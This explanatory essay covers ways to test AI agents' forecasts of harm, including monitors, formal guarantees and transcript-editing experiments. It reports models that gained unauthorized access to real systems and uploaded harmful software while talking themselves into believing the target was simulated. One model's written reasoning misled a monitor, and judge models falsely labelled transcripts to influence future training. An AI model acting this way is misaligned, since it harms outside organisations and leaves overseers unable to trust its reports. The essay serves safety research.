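One remedy is to replay the blocked actions in a sandbox. The engineer has to save a snapshot of the server when the guard blocks an action, because the server will change before the replay. The replay also has to continue past the deadline in the forecast record.

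Where the stakes are low and someone can undo the action, which rules out deleting "old-runs", the engineer can instead let a random share of blocked actions go ahead. Suppose the guard has blocked 200 such actions, the engineer releases 40 chosen at random, and 9 of those break something. Each released action represents five blocked ones, so an estimated 45 of the 200 were harmful. With only 40 trials, the true number could plausibly be from about 25 to 75. The agent must not be able to tell which actions the engineer will release, or it could behave differently on those.

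Expert judgement may be the only way to judge forecasts about actions that are irreversible and depend on people. The directory's owner, for example, can often say at once whether a deletion would have done harm. An expert who sees the guard's verdict first will tend to agree with it, so the engineer should hide it until the expert has answered. The engineer can also include some actions with known outcomes to see how often the expert is wrong.

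| Remedy | What it reveals | What it misses | Where to use it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sandbox replay | Effects inside the copy | People's reactions, other machines, anything after the replay ends | Files, software and settings |
| Random release | Real outcomes, including unexpected ones | Rare harm, unless the sample is large | Cheap, reversible actions |
| Expert judgement | Whether the action would have hurt someone | Whatever the expert doesn't know | Messages, payments and permanent deletions |

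### How well AI systems forecast public events

AI systems now do well in forecasting contests where the outcomes are public. Metaculus, a forecasting platform, runs one called FutureEval, in which AI programs ("bots") compete with professional forecasters. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports how a team of bots scored relative to a team of professionals, in points per question, where 0 would mean the teams were equally good.

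| Season | Bots' score relative to professionals |
|---|---|
| Q3 2024 | −11.3 |
| Q4 2024 | −8.9 |
| Q1 2025 | −17.7 |
| Q2 2025 | −20.03 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

The summer gap has a p-value of 0.935, meaning that two equally good teams would show a gap at least this large in about 94 percent of such contests. Any difference between the teams is hard to detect, though the result doesn't prove them equal. The bot team consisted of the ten best performers, and a team of all 274 bots scored −12.08. Four of the ten professionals individually beat every bot.

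Results on a separate benchmark support the same conclusion, as the Forecasting Research Institute reports in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. But *The copier line* reports that, of 527 forecasters on ForecastBench, 442 scored worse than they would have by copying the market price they were shown, and none demonstrably beat it.

There is no market price for whether anyone still uses "old-runs". The contest questions also differ from an agent's in how they are posed and resolved. *FutureEval Spring Results* gives as typical examples how many vehicles Tesla would deliver in the first quarter of 2026 and whether OpenAI would file for a public offering by March 15. These questions come with the event and deadline already chosen, whereas the server agent has to think of the reporting job before it can estimate how likely the job is to fail. Tesla's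 deliveries also become public whatever the bots predict, but an agent that forecasts harm may cancel the action, and then nobody learns whether the harm would have occurred.

The evidence on agents' forecasts about their own work is less favorable, since every model in *OWE-Bench* overestimated its own score on average. Several thousand forecast records like the one above, with sandbox replays for the blocked actions, would be a much better test of an agent than a contest about public events.

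### Guaranteed safe AI

Even a long record of good scores covers only the kinds of situation in which the agent has already acted. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, argue that safety-critical systems need a quantitative guarantee, and that testing alone can't provide one. They call systems with such a guarantee "guaranteed safe AI" and build it from three parts:

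- A world model describes mathematically how the system's actions affect the world. For the server, it could list every file, every scheduled job and the files each job reads.
- A safety specification states which effects are acceptable, for example "every scheduled job can always read the tables it needs".
- A verifier produces a proof that the system meets the specification in the world model, or a reliable upper limit on the probability that it won't.

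Suppose the agent plans to make a compressed copy of the tables, change the reporting job to read the copy, and only then delete the originals. The verifier would check that, whenever the job starts, it finds a readable version of the tables. If the agent deleted the originals before changing the job, the proof would fail, because the job could start between those two steps and try to read the deleted tables.

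Most of the difficulty is in the world model and the specification. People are hard to model, so Dalrymple et al. suggest that the world model list everything a person might do, without probabilities, and that the verifier check each possibility. In the server example, a colleague might open any of the old files tomorrow, so a plan that permanently deletes them would fail a specification that protects the colleague's access, while a plan that leaves a readable copy could pass. The specification can also be wrong. For example, it might require only that a job can read its tables, and the job could meet that requirement and still produce a false report.

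Each of the three parts can be weaker or stronger. Dalrymple and colleagues rank world models from level 0 (none) to level 5 (no model needed, because the specification holds in every possible world). A black-box simulator learned from data, such as Qwen-AgentWorld, is at level 1, and a causal model that human experts have fully audited is at level 3. For the verifier, they want at least a method that shows how much it has left unchecked.

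### Probabilistic model checking with Pro2Guard

Wang and Sun (2025), in *Pro2Guard*, apply part of this idea to LLM agents. Their monitor uses a Markov chain, a model with a limited number of states in which the probability of the next state depends only on the current one. A small chain for the server agent might look like this:

| Current state | Nothing changed | Files compressed, job not updated | Job fails | Finished safely |
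|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing changed | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.7 |
| Files compressed, job not updated | 0.2 | 0 | 0.3 | 0.5 |

Each row gives the probabilities of the next state. Let x be the probability of eventually reaching a failed job when nothing has changed yet, and y the same probability once the agent has compressed the files. Then

x = 0.2x + 0.1y

y = 0.3 + 0.2x

The first equation gives x = y/8. Substituting this into the second gives y = 0.3 + 0.025y, so y is about 31 percent and x is about 3.8 percent. If the engineer allows a risk of 5 percent, the monitor does not intervene at the start but does so after the compression, when the agent can still update the job.

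Wang and Sun give the example of a household robot that might heat a metal fork in a microwave. The risk is 4 percent at the start and 34 percent once the fork is inside, so the monitor intervenes before the robot switches the microwave on. This works because the mistake can be undone before it causes harm. Deleting "old-runs" leaves no such opportunity, so a monitor would have to calculate the risk of the deletion before the agent carries it out.

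To build the chain, the monitor's designers run the agent repeatedly, reduce each observation to a few true-or-false facts, and count the transitions. They add 1 to the count of every possible transition so that unseen ones don't get a probability of zero. If the agent left the compressed state 20 times without a job failing, and three transitions were possible, the estimated probability of failure would be (0 + 1)/(20 + 3), or 4.3 percent.

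The next table shows results for an agent running GPT-4o-mini, an older model, on simulated household tasks.

| Monitor | Unsafe outcomes | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 40.6% | 59.4% |
| Stops the agent if risk exceeds 10% | 2.6% | 10.4% |
| Stops the agent if risk exceeds 50% | 21.4% | 41.1% |
| Warns the agent if risk exceeds 10% | 14.1% | 47.7% |

The paper's summary reports "80.4% task completion" for the warning version, but that is a share of the 59.4 percent of tasks that the agent completed without a monitor. In the paper's best result for self-driving cars, the monitor predicted a collision 38.66 seconds ahead, but at a setting that also raised a false alarm in every safe scenario. At the setting with no false alarms, it gave 12.57 seconds' warning of the same collision and as little as 0.01 seconds in another scenario.

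Wang and Sun also prove that, given enough recorded runs, the estimated risk is within 10 percentage points of the true risk with 95 percent confidence. For household tasks, the stronger version of this guarantee requires between 530 and about 100,000 runs. The experiments used 30, so this version didn't apply to the monitors they tested. Even with it, the true risk could be nearly 14 percent when the estimate is 3.8 percent.

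The guarantee also doesn't cover the choice of states. Whether the server agent updates the job probably depends on whether it has read the job schedule. If the chain doesn't track that, it assigns the same 31 percent to an agent that has read the schedule and one that hasn't. And if the chain leaves out the reporting job, it can't predict the failure at all.

### A bound from the most cautious plausible theory

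In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024) look for an upper limit on risk when nobody knows which model of the world is right. They assume that one of the candidate models is correct. Most of the models may be wrong about a danger, but the true risk can't be higher than the highest risk that any of them predicts. Since some models fit the evidence better than others, only the plausible ones should be used to set the limit.

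Suppose the server agent considers four theories about "old-runs" and has updated their probabilities on everything it has seen:

| Theory | Probability | Risk of harm from deletion if true |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody uses the directory | 60% | 0.1% |
| Someone looks at it occasionally | 30% | 2% |
| A monthly job reads it | 9% | 95% |
| It holds another group's only copy of its data | 1% | 100% |

The weighted average risk is about 10 percent. To compute the bound, the agent ranks the theories from most to least probable and keeps each one whose probability is at least α times the combined probability of that theory and all those ranked above it. The bound is the highest risk among the theories it keeps.

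| α | Theories kept | Bound on the risk |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | The first two | 2% |
| 5% | The first three | 95% |
| 0.4% | All four | 100% |

Bengio and colleagues prove that the bound holds at every moment and for every action, with probability at least 1 − δ, if α is smaller than δ times the probability that the true theory had at the start. If it started at 10 percent and the engineer accepts a 5 percent chance that the bound fails, α must be below 0.5 percent. The proof has three steps:

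1. Take 1 divided by the current probability of the true theory. As evidence comes in, this number doesn't rise on average. It starts at 10 in the example.
2. A positive quantity that doesn't rise on average has at most a 5 percent chance of ever growing twentyfold. So with 95 percent probability the number stays below 200, and the true theory's probability stays above 0.5 percent.
3. The combined probability of any group of theories is at most 1, so a theory with more than 0.5 percent always passes the test when α is below 0.5 percent. The true theory is therefore among those kept, and the highest risk is at least as high as the true one.

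The proof requires the true theory to be on the agent's list from the start. An agent that has never considered other users has only the first theory, so the 0.1 percent it computes is not a guaranteed bound. The agent must also compute the probabilities correctly, which is rarely feasible for realistic sets of theories, and an approximation may contain errors that the acting agent learns to exploit. Finally, harm has to be recorded. Theories that define harm as "a job failed" and as "the log shows that a job failed" make the same predictions until the log breaks, so evidence can't distinguish them before then. Bengio and colleagues point out that both theories would stay on the list until that happens, so the guard could still block a first attempt to tamper with the log if the true theory counts tampering as harm.

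They tested the bound in a simple game with ten actions, in which a reward above a certain level triggers an explosion that ends the episode. The true theory was always on the agent's list. With a small α, the guard blocked almost everything, so the agent rarely triggered an explosion but earned little reward. With α close to 1, the guard blocked little and the agent often triggered one. Intermediate values did slightly better or slightly worse than a guard that used the average risk. The guarantee therefore requires blocking many actions, even under ideal conditions.

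The risk limit for each action also has to be much lower than the acceptable overall risk. In this game, a 10 percent risk of an explosion on each of 25 actions gives a 93 percent chance of at least one explosion.

### A proof holds only for its model

Claude Code deleted a developer's working files while clearing a test copy, because it mistook the many pointers in the copy for ordinary folders. A verifier could have proved that clearing ordinary folders inside the copy leaves everything outside it untouched. That proof would have been valid, but it wouldn't have saved the files, because it didn't cover pointers. Critics of guaranteed safe AI argue that the world is too complex for any model to rule out such surprises.

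Dalrymple and colleagues reply that the model can include its own uncertainty. If it is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a plan that is provably safe in the model is safe in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ over n steps. With ε at 0.1 percent, that is about 90 percent for 100 steps and 37 percent for 1,000. But no proof inside the model can establish ε, so someone has to supply it. A model that omits the reporting job is wrong about that job every time, so an ε of 0.1 percent would understate its error.

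They also argue that if an AI could carry out complicated plans reliably enough to threaten humanity, that would show that sufficiently accurate world models are possible. That may be true of the most extreme dangers, but agents can do serious damage without an accurate world model. The PocketOS agent deleted a company's database by acting on one wrong guess with a powerful token.

Their most persuasive reply is that every approach to safety rests on assumptions about the world, and building a formal model at least requires writing them down. A colleague who reads "no scheduled job uses this directory" in the list of assumptions can object. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) goes further, proposing agents that measure the error of their learned models and correct those models as they act. This should work well for frequent actions, but an agent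 has few chances to measure its error on a deletion it has never performed.

An engineer can also prove a narrower claim, such as that the agent's account can't write outside its own folder. The proof depends on the operating system's permission code and the account's settings, and requires no predictions about colleagues. However, this restriction also prevents the agent from cleaning up the shared directory at all. Dalrymple et al. list other modest targets, such as DNA synthesizers that provably can't make certain pathogens.

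### ARIA and LawZero in 2026

The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) has moved towards narrower targets of this kind. In early 2024, its Safeguarded AI programme, which David Dalrymple led at first, had the broader aim of showing that frontier AI could bring real economic benefits in safety-critical fields (Ammann, *Safeguarded AI*). In November 2025, ARIA (2025) explained that it had cancelled a planned phase of machine-learning research because the programme's leaders expected ordinary frontier models to acquire many of the necessary abilities soon anyway.

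Nora Ammann has since taken over as director. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page describes a shift towards applications, probably starting with cybersecurity and microelectronics, and a plan to turn the programme's tools into open infrastructure. ARIA is also spending £22 million on eight projects to test whether AI can help prove that widely used software and hardware is correct. The projects' aims range from containing AI agents to protecting code on millions of Android devices. Software suits the method because the program's code supplies much of the world model. The projects will have to test whether the proofs scale to such large systems.

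LawZero, a nonprofit that Yoshua Bengio launched in Montreal in June 2025, is working on the predictor. Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?* puts LawZero's initial philanthropic funding at $40 million. LawZero's planned system, Scientist AI, would estimate probabilities without pursuing goals and could serve as a guard for other agents. In July 2026, LawZero published a formal safety case, *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*.

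LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) proposes training a predictor to distinguish "someone claimed X" from "X is true", so that it could learn from human writing without adopting the writers' aims. Training would also never reward the predictor for the effects of its answers. This would remove one incentive to choose a forecast for its effects, which matters when a forecast can change its own outcome. The paper argues that serious harm would require coordinated dishonesty across many answers, and that under its stated conditions such training is extremely unlikely to produce a predictor that is dishonest in this way.

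LawZero proposes experiments to test those conditions. It limits the safety case to hidden goals in the predictor, leaving out deliberate misuse, honest mistakes and larger agents built on the predictor. The server example falls under honest mistakes, since a predictor with no hidden goals could still approve the deletion if it had no evidence of the reporting job.

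## Testing whether a forecast drives the decision

A forecast can be accurate and well calibrated without affecting what the agent does. An engineer can test whether it has an effect by changing the forecast, keeping everything else the same, and seeing whether the agent's choice changes.

### Changing only the forecast

For the server agent's decision about deleting "old-runs", the test could go like this:

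1. Save the run just before the decision, including everything the agent has read and written.
2. Make several versions that differ only in the forecast. One might give a 0.1 percent chance that someone still uses the files, and another 5 percent.
3. Continue each version many times, because a language model can choose differently from one run to the next.
4. Compare how often the agent deletes the directory in each version.
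5. Repeat the test with a change that shouldn't matter, such as a reworded forecast with the same probability. This shows how much the agent reacts to any edit at all.

With 50 runs of each version, chance alone can produce a gap of nearly 20 percentage points, so detecting a smaller effect takes more runs. Zhao and colleagues ran this kind of test on guards by inverting the forecasts.

The forecasts used in the test have to differ enough to change the best action. Under the scoring rule from the first section, compressing the directory is best whether the forecast is 1 or 3 percent, so an agent that does so in both cases may be using the forecast correctly.

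An agent's choice also depends on how much weight it gives to harm. Suppose three agents receive the same forecasts. The first gives permanent data loss a weight of 20, as its designers intended. The second gives it a weight of only 0.4, and the third ignores the forecasts and always deletes.

| Forecast that someone needs the files | Counts the loss as 20 | Counts the loss as 0.4 | Ignores the forecast |
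|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | Delete | Delete | Delete |
| 5% | Ask | Delete | Delete |
| 30% | Ask | Delete | Delete |
| 100% | Ask | Ask | Delete |

All three agents would delete when the forecast probability of harm is 0.1 percent, so a single deletion at that level can't distinguish them. If the engineer tested only 0.1 and 5 percent, the second agent would also seem to ignore forecasts, because it stops deleting only when the probability of harm is above 50 percent.

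### What Claude Mythos 5 wrote and what it did

In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorized access to other organizations' systems during cybersecurity tests. The models' task was to break into a fictional target. Their instructions said they had no internet access, but a configuration error had given them access. Whether an action was harmless therefore depended on whether the system it reached was real.

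Anthropic was most concerned about Claude Mythos 5, which uploaded harmful software to a public registry. In its written reasoning, the model repeatedly called its surroundings a simulation, which would have made the upload harmless. To see whether the evidence supported that, the researchers showed each result the model had received, on its own, to a fresh copy of Mythos 5. The copies judged 79 percent of the results to be signs of a real system, but during the incident the model had clearly described only about 1 percent of them that way.

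The researchers also paused the transcript at many points and asked the model whether its actions might affect real systems. Shortly after it committed to the upload, the model acknowledged this possibility in about 88 percent of its answers. That share fell to about 15 percent some 180 actions later and was close to zero by the time of the upload. When the model admitted some chance of harm, the researchers asked why it was continuing. It took back the admission in 56 percent of those cases and stopped or limited what it was doing in only 7 percent. This looks like motivated prediction, in which the forecast changes to fit the action.

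This evidence doesn't show what the model would have done if it had expected real harm. To test this, the researchers reran it from two points, one before any harmful action and one just before it committed to the upload. They edited the preceding output to make the surroundings look more clearly real or more clearly simulated.

At the later point, when the model saw clearer evidence that the situation was real, it wrote that the target might be real in about 88 percent of reruns, up from about 11 percent. Yet it went ahead in about 45 percent of reruns whichever version it saw. At the earlier point, the share of reruns in which it acted outside its test environment stayed between 74 and 89 percent. When the researchers asked afterwards whether its actions might affect real people or systems, the model acknowledged that they might in 17 percent of reruns with clearer evidence of reality,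 10 percent with no edit and 3 percent with evidence of a simulation. The margins of error on these three figures are wide, so the change in what the model wrote about the target is the stronger result.

The researchers then added a line stating that the host was live on the public internet and not a replica. In these reruns, the model never uploaded the package by its original route, but in 22 percent of them it looked for a simulated way to upload it.

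Mythos 5 therefore behaved somewhat like the agent that counts the loss as 0.4, which responds to forecasts but stops only at a much higher probability of harm than its designers intended. But the model may also have written "this might be real" while treating the chance as tiny. In one exchange, it put the chance at 5 percent, then lowered it to between 1 and 2 percent when asked why it was proceeding. The experiment can't fully distinguish between a model that gives harm too little weight and one that underestimates its probability. Either would be a serious fault in an agent whose actions can affect strangers.

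The model's own earlier actions also affected its decision. The researchers inserted a reminder that only the systems named in the task were in scope, then varied how many turns the model took between the reminder and the decision.

| Turns since the reminder | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | No reminder |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reruns in which the model stopped | 90% | 55% | 45% | 40% | 0% |

A warning at the start of a long run may have little effect by the time it is needed. The reruns don't show how Mythos 5 would have behaved from a fresh start, because each one started from a transcript in which the model was already heading towards the upload. Language models classified most of the answers, and the researchers trust comparisons between versions more than the absolute rates.

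The written forecast also misled a monitor. One of Anthropic's monitoring systems flagged only about 1 percent of the model's actions when given the transcript, but about 50 percent with the model's reasoning removed. An engineer who uses a language model to review an agent's actions should therefore also run the review without the agent's explanations.

### Claude Opus 4.7 and authorization

Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that had nearly the same name as its fictional target. It wrote openly that the company's website was real, and confirmed this in 89 percent of its answers to follow-up questions. But in 75 percent of answers to another question, it said that it had authorization. The researchers made three different edits to its transcript:

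| Edit | Any action against the company | Actions beyond reading |
|---|---|---|
| None | 69% | 21% |
| A record showing that the company was real | 67% | 17% |
| A notice from the company's system that access was not permitted | 23% | 2% |
| A note to the model prohibiting access | 0% | 0% |

More evidence that the company was real barely changed the model's conduct, because the model already accepted that, but evidence about authorization changed it substantially. If the researchers had tested only the evidence about the company, they might have concluded that evidence had no effect on the model's conduct. So the test has to change the expectation that the decision depends on, and that expectation may not be apparent from the agent's reasoning. Opus 4.7 questioned its authorization in only 1.5 percent of reruns, but when the researchers asked who had granted it, the model conceded every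 time that its actions were not permitted.

The two models' results aren't directly comparable because the tasks and edits were different. The last row also partly measures obedience, since a prohibition tells the model what to do as well as giving it evidence about the world.

### Why Anthropic withdrew its first account

Anthropic first described three of the incidents on July 30, in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). It said that Claude had believed the systems it reached were part of the exercise, and called the incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure" than a failure of alignment. In September, Anthropic wrote that it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based only on Claude's own account of them. It now attributes the incidents partly to biased reasoning and recklessness, although it still found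 no sign that the models had goals beyond their assigned task.

The July account also described as encouraging that an internal research model, the newest of the three, had stopped its attack after recognizing a real company. When the researchers reran that model from the point where it had stopped, it backed off within ten actions in only 5.5 percent of reruns. One good outcome in a transcript is therefore weak evidence of how a model usually decides. If the model had an independent 5.5 percent chance of stopping in every ten actions, it would have about a 43 percent chance of stopping within a hundred. If its decisions were strongly correlated, it might never have stopped.

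This model did respond to what it expected. Replacing the company's name with a fictitious one, or making other details look fake, reduced the stopping rate from 5.5 percent to zero. Starting its reasoning with a statement that the situation was real raised the rate to 100 percent. A neutral opening also raised it, to 14 percent, so an engineer needs a control edit for comparison. When the instructions offered a way to report that the task had become impossible, the model also abandoned the task in every rerun after its original target went down, so a safe way to give up can change a decision without improving the forecast.

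Anthropic later put newer models in a simulated version of the Mythos 5 incident. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in 82 percent of runs, compared with 31 percent for Claude Opus 5 and 33 percent for Claude Mythos 5.1. The two newer models took such actions only after writing that their surroundings were simulated. They were right this time, so the results can't show whether they would act the same way if they mistook a real system for a simulation.

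### When the forecast should make no difference

In the incidents, the models' expectations affected their actions too little. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) reports a cleaner experiment in which an expectation had too much effect. Language models acting as judges had to label 18 transcripts by whether another model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, had complied with its operator's instructions. In each transcript, Sonnet had refused an instruction on ethical grounds, for example because the work would support mass surveillance, so the correct label was "non-compliant".

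The researchers changed only what the prompt said about how developers would use the labels. In the standard version, developers would use transcripts labeled "non-compliant" to train future models away from such behavior. In the reversed version, they would use transcripts labeled "compliant" for this purpose. A third version left out the consequence.

Claude Opus 4.8 gave the false label in 74.4 percent of 90 calls with the standard version and in 3.3 percent with the reversed one. For Claude Mythos Preview, the rates were 85.6 percent with the standard version, 16.7 percent with the reversed one and 27.8 percent with no stated consequence. The transcripts and the correct label stayed the same, so the stated consequence must have caused the differences. The judges' written reasoning was often consistent with this. Some judges acknowledged that the model had refused, but chose the false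 label to avoid training future models to obey harmful requests.

The question was arguably ambiguous, since a model that refuses an unethical instruction could be complying with a higher rule. A stricter definition reduced the problem, and Opus 4.8 then gave the correct label in 92.2 percent of standard calls. But ambiguity can't explain why reversing the consequence had such a large effect under the original definition. The lack of another option doesn't fully explain the errors either, because Opus 4.8 still gave the false label in 16.7 percent of standard calls when the original prompt allowed judges to decline.

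Lynch and colleagues found much lower rates for models from other developers, between 1.1 and 14.4 percent with the standard version. They caution against ranking developers by these rates because they chose transcripts about values that Claude models tend to defend. In a smaller test, models completed a simulated audit before giving a label. Claude Opus 4.6 gave the false label in all 10 standard runs and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 7 of 10. When the consequence was reversed, no model gave the false label in 30 runs.

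An engineer who uses a language model to score forecasts should therefore avoid telling it what the scores will be used for. This may not be enough, since Mythos Preview's figure was 27.8 percent when no consequence was stated. Having the model score the same sample of cases under opposite stated consequences would show how much its scores depend on what it is told.

### Finding look-ahead inside a network

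Before researchers can edit a forecast that a network makes without writing it out, they have to find it in the network's activations, the numbers it computes between input and output. They often start by training a probe, a simple classifier, to read a particular fact from the activations.

Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, studied an agent that plays Sokoban and has no separate world model. For each square on the board, a probe predicted whether the agent would later push a box off it, and in which direction. The smallest probes, which had 160 parameters and received only the activations for that one square, did far better than probes that received the original board instead. Without this comparison, a probe's success could mean that it had computed the answer itself.

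Even with a good comparison, a probe shows only that the information is present in the network. The network may compute it for another purpose or not use it at all. So Bush and colleagues also altered the plans they had found, and this steered the agent. They count an agent as planning only if it forms plans, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and acts on them. The experiment on planned rhymes showed that Claude 3.5 Haiku meets the last condition, because suppressing the planned word changed the line.

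Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, combined probes with a method called activation patching. They used Leela's move-choosing network without its usual search and tested it on about 22,500 difficult puzzles that it solves correctly. The method has four steps:

1. Make a small change to the board, such as adding a piece, that strongly affects which move Leela prefers.
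2. Run the network on both the original and the changed board.
3. Run it on the original again, but replace the activations for one square with those from the changed board.
4. Measure how much less likely the network is to choose the correct move.

The most informative square was the one where the player's following move would land, after the opponent's reply. Replacing that square's activations in one later layer had an average effect equivalent to reducing the correct move's probability from 50 to 13 percent. For the most influential square not directly involved in the moves, the equivalent drop was to about 37 percent. A probe also predicted the player's following move with 92 percent accuracy, compared with 15 percent for probes on an untrained copy of the network.

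*Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) found that the chess network Leela can process information about positions up to seven moves ahead and considers several lines of play. How it looks ahead varies greatly with the position, so finding look-ahead in one position is weak evidence that the network uses it in another.

A prediction can also influence a decision without determining it. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* reads off the move that Leela would choose at each layer, and collects 8,648 puzzles in which an earlier layer chose the winning move but the final output was a different move. Look-ahead still worked in these puzzles, and a probe could predict the player's following move with up to 79 percent accuracy. In one puzzle, cutting a single connection that carries look-ahead information reduced the winning move's probability from 5.8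 to 1.0 percent. The look-ahead therefore had an effect, but the network preferred another move with or without it.

The cause seems to be a learned preference for safe play, since many of the winning moves involve sacrificing a piece. When the researchers adjusted the activations to put less weight on the opponent's threats, Leela solved 71.7 percent of these puzzles. On a general set of 10,000 puzzles, Leela solved 519 more with the same adjustment but failed 129 it had solved before. An engineer who finds accurate look-ahead in a network therefore still has to check how often the final choice follows it.

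For large language models, the evidence is weaker. Anthropic's researchers used a tool that describes a model's activations in ordinary sentences. Mythos 5 had explicitly called its surroundings simulated in 234 of its actions, and for 44 of these the tool's description included a sign that the surroundings were real. Its descriptions can include made-up details, and Anthropic treats the result as inconclusive. As with a probe, even a correct description would show only what the activations contained, not whether that content influenced the upload.

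### Extracting a world model from behavior

Activations aren't always available, because companies often keep their models' internals private. But an agent's choices are sometimes enough to reconstruct a model of its environment, as Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) prove in *General agents contain world models* (also cited as *General agents need world models*).

The theorem concerns an agent that can pursue many different goals of at most n steps each. For every such goal, the agent's chance of success must be at least 1 − δ times the best achievable chance. Someone who can give the agent goals and watch its choices can then estimate the probability P that an action leads to a particular result.

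Suppose a program in a test environment crashes 30 percent of the time when the agent runs it. The agent can restart it after each crash. An observer who doesn't know the 30 percent can find it as follows:

1. Offer the agent two ways to succeed. Over 20 runs, the program must crash either at most r times or more than r times. The agent commits to one of these with its first action.
2. Repeat the offer for every r from 0 to 20.
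3. Find the value of r at which the agent's choice switches.

Suppose each of 20 independent runs has a 30 percent chance of a crash, and an agent has to pick the likelier of two outcomes. Between "more than 5 crashes" and "at most 5 crashes", a perfect agent would choose "more than 5", which has a 58 percent chance. Between "more than 6 crashes" and "at most 6 crashes", it would choose "at most 6", which has a 61 percent chance. From this switch, an observer can work out that the probability of a crash in each run is between about 28 and 33 percent, without asking the agent for a probability or looking inside it.

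For an imperfect agent, the error in the estimate is at most

√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

With n = 101 and δ = 10 percent, the limit on the error is about 7 percentage points when P is 30 percent. When P is 1 percent, the limit is 1.5 points, which is larger than P. An agent can therefore meet the theorem's standard of competence without distinguishing a 1 percent risk from no risk. To guarantee an error of at most 0.1 points at that probability, the agent would have to meet the standard on goals with about 22,000 steps.

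The theorem doesn't apply to agents that pursue only immediate results. Such an agent needs to know which action is most likely to work, but not how likely it is to work. Richens and colleagues prove that even when such an agent always chooses the best action, its choices reveal nothing useful about the probabilities.

The method was also tested on an agent in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. The agent failed completely at some goals, which breaks the theorem's assumption, but the average error still fell as the agent learned to handle longer goals, at about the rate expected from the theorem. This is encouraging, but a shared server has vastly more than 20 states.

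### What the theorem leaves open

The theorem assumes that the agent can get from any state to any other. It therefore doesn't cover actions that do permanent harm, such as deleting "old-runs" from a server that keeps no backup, and those are the actions for which foresight matters most.

It also assumes that the agent sees the whole state, but the server agent can't see the reporting job in a directory listing. A later paper, *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026), extends the result to agents that see only part of the state.

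A sceptic could object that the result follows mostly from the assumption that the agent is competent. Choosing well between "at most 6 crashes" and "more than 6 crashes" is close to stating the probability of a crash, so it isn't surprising that the choices of an agent that always chooses well reveal that probability. Richens and colleagues would reply that the goals are simple and that the proof needs only a small set of them. That is a fair answer for agents as general as the theorem requires, but an evaluator would have to show that a particular agent is that general.

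The theorem also does not show that the agent uses a world model to plan. The agent "contains" a world model in the sense that someone could compute the probabilities from its choices. That would also be true of an enormous table listing the right action for every goal. Richens and colleagues acknowledge this limit.

The method's biggest limitation for judging an incident is that it recovers the true probabilities, not the agent's estimates of them, which may be wrong. Anthropic wanted to know what Mythos 5 had expected to happen, and was concerned that this might differ from reality. Richens and colleagues offer a variant that recovers an agent's own model, but it assumes that the agent acts almost optimally according to that model. There is little reason to think Mythos 5 met that condition, since it contradicted itself when questioned and often continued after writing that its target might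 be real.
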